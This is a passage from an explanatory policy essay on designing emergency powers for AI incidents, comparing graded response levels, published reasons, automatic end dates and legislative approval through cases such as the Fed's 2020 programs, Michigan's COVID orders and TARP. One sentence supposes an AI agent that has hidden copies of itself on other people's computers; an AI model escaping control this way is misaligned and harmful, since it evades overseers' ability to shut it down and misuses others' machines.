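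A separate Chinese framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025, grades a model by what it can do. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protections and more oversight. One that crosses a "red line", for instance by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, may face limits on further development or release. Developers who follow this framework can act before anyone is hurt, which the homeland security secretary could not do under the AI Kill Switch Act.

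China's experience provides little evidence on whether graded levels keep a power from being curtailed, because its officials don't face independent courts or competitive elections. The rules are also still incomplete. Zhang and colleagues call the country's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness underdeveloped and note that current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems and focus less on catastrophes.

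Western cases offer some support for graded levels of response, such as the CDC's county levels for masks and the milder measures that England could have tried first. But officials could move up the levels too slowly. If they had to spend two days at each of four levels before moving up, they would reach the highest after six days, twice as long as the July attack. They need to be able to start at the highest level when the evidence justifies it. Companies will also dispute which level an incident belongs to, so officials should be able to act before the dispute is settled.

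**Publishing reasons** causes almost no delay if officials do it after they act, as the Fed did in 2020. The Commerce Department did not publish its evidence against Fable, which left Anthropic's account more convincing. Officials sometimes have good reason to keep details secret, since a full description of a security flaw could help attackers, but they could still give the public a summary and show congressional committees the rest. The evidence that publishing reasons helps officials keep a power is weak. Congress restricted the Fed's programs in December 2020 even though the Fed had disclosed individual transactions.

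**Automatic end dates** don't slow the first response either, but they reassure opponents only if officials respect them. In Michigan, for example, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on two laws, one of which let an emergency last 28 days unless the legislature extended it. When the legislature refused in April 2020, she ended the emergency and declared the same one again. *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Postell, 2022) reports that the state's supreme court held unanimously that she could not do this. The court also struck down the other law, from 1945, by four votes to three, partly because it had no time limit.

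The effect of an end date depends heavily on who can renew the order. If the official can, as the Fed could in 2020 with the Treasury's approval, the end date mainly forces her to justify herself again. If only the legislature can, the response may stop because lawmakers are not in session. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a Kentucky governor dealing with tornadoes and a breached dam. After 30 days, the governor would need a part-time legislature to return and extend the emergency. Thirty days should be long enough for most AI incidents, but perhaps not for an agent that has hidden copies of itself on other people's computers.

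The president's tariff powers include a similar limit. After losing in the Supreme Court, Trump turned to a trade law that allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days, unless Congress extends them, according to Mondaq's *SCOTUS Disarms President Trump in Trade War Scrapping Tariff Authority*. A power with these limits is less useful to an official than an open-ended one, but opponents know when it will end.

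**Early legislative approval** probably does the most to keep an emergency power available for later crises, but it is the slowest option. Congress voted to back the Fed's 2020 programs, which gave the Fed political cover it had lacked when it rescued AIG. In *Respect the Process*, Chu and Williamson (2025) used experiments and comparisons between countries to show that citizens penalize leaders who bypass representative institutions, though less when they share the leader's goals.

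Informal support is faster to gather. Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, argue that courts should accept sweeping emergency measures only if they have broad support across party lines, don't unfairly burden vulnerable groups and come with an end date. Of the three American examples they examine in detail, only President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry meets all three conditions. Congress had not explicitly authorized it, but the incoming president and the leaders of both parties supported it. Gathering such support could take a few phone calls. Critics writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation reply that a crisis can create a "mirage of consensus", because frightened people accept measures they would normally resist and opponents keep quiet. An end date at least gives both groups a chance to reconsider.

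Congress needed more than two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy to create TARP, so officials can't wait for a vote during a three-day attack. Lawmakers can instead approve a power beforehand by statute or review its use soon afterward. Schwab proposes that an emergency declaration automatically call the legislature into session so that lawmakers can respond quickly, but the order would stay in force if they didn't. He would also let them change particular orders while leaving the rest of the response in place.

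Legislative approval does little to protect an emergency measure in court unless it is explicit. Congress extended the CDC's first eviction ban by a month, but the courts still blocked the later ban.
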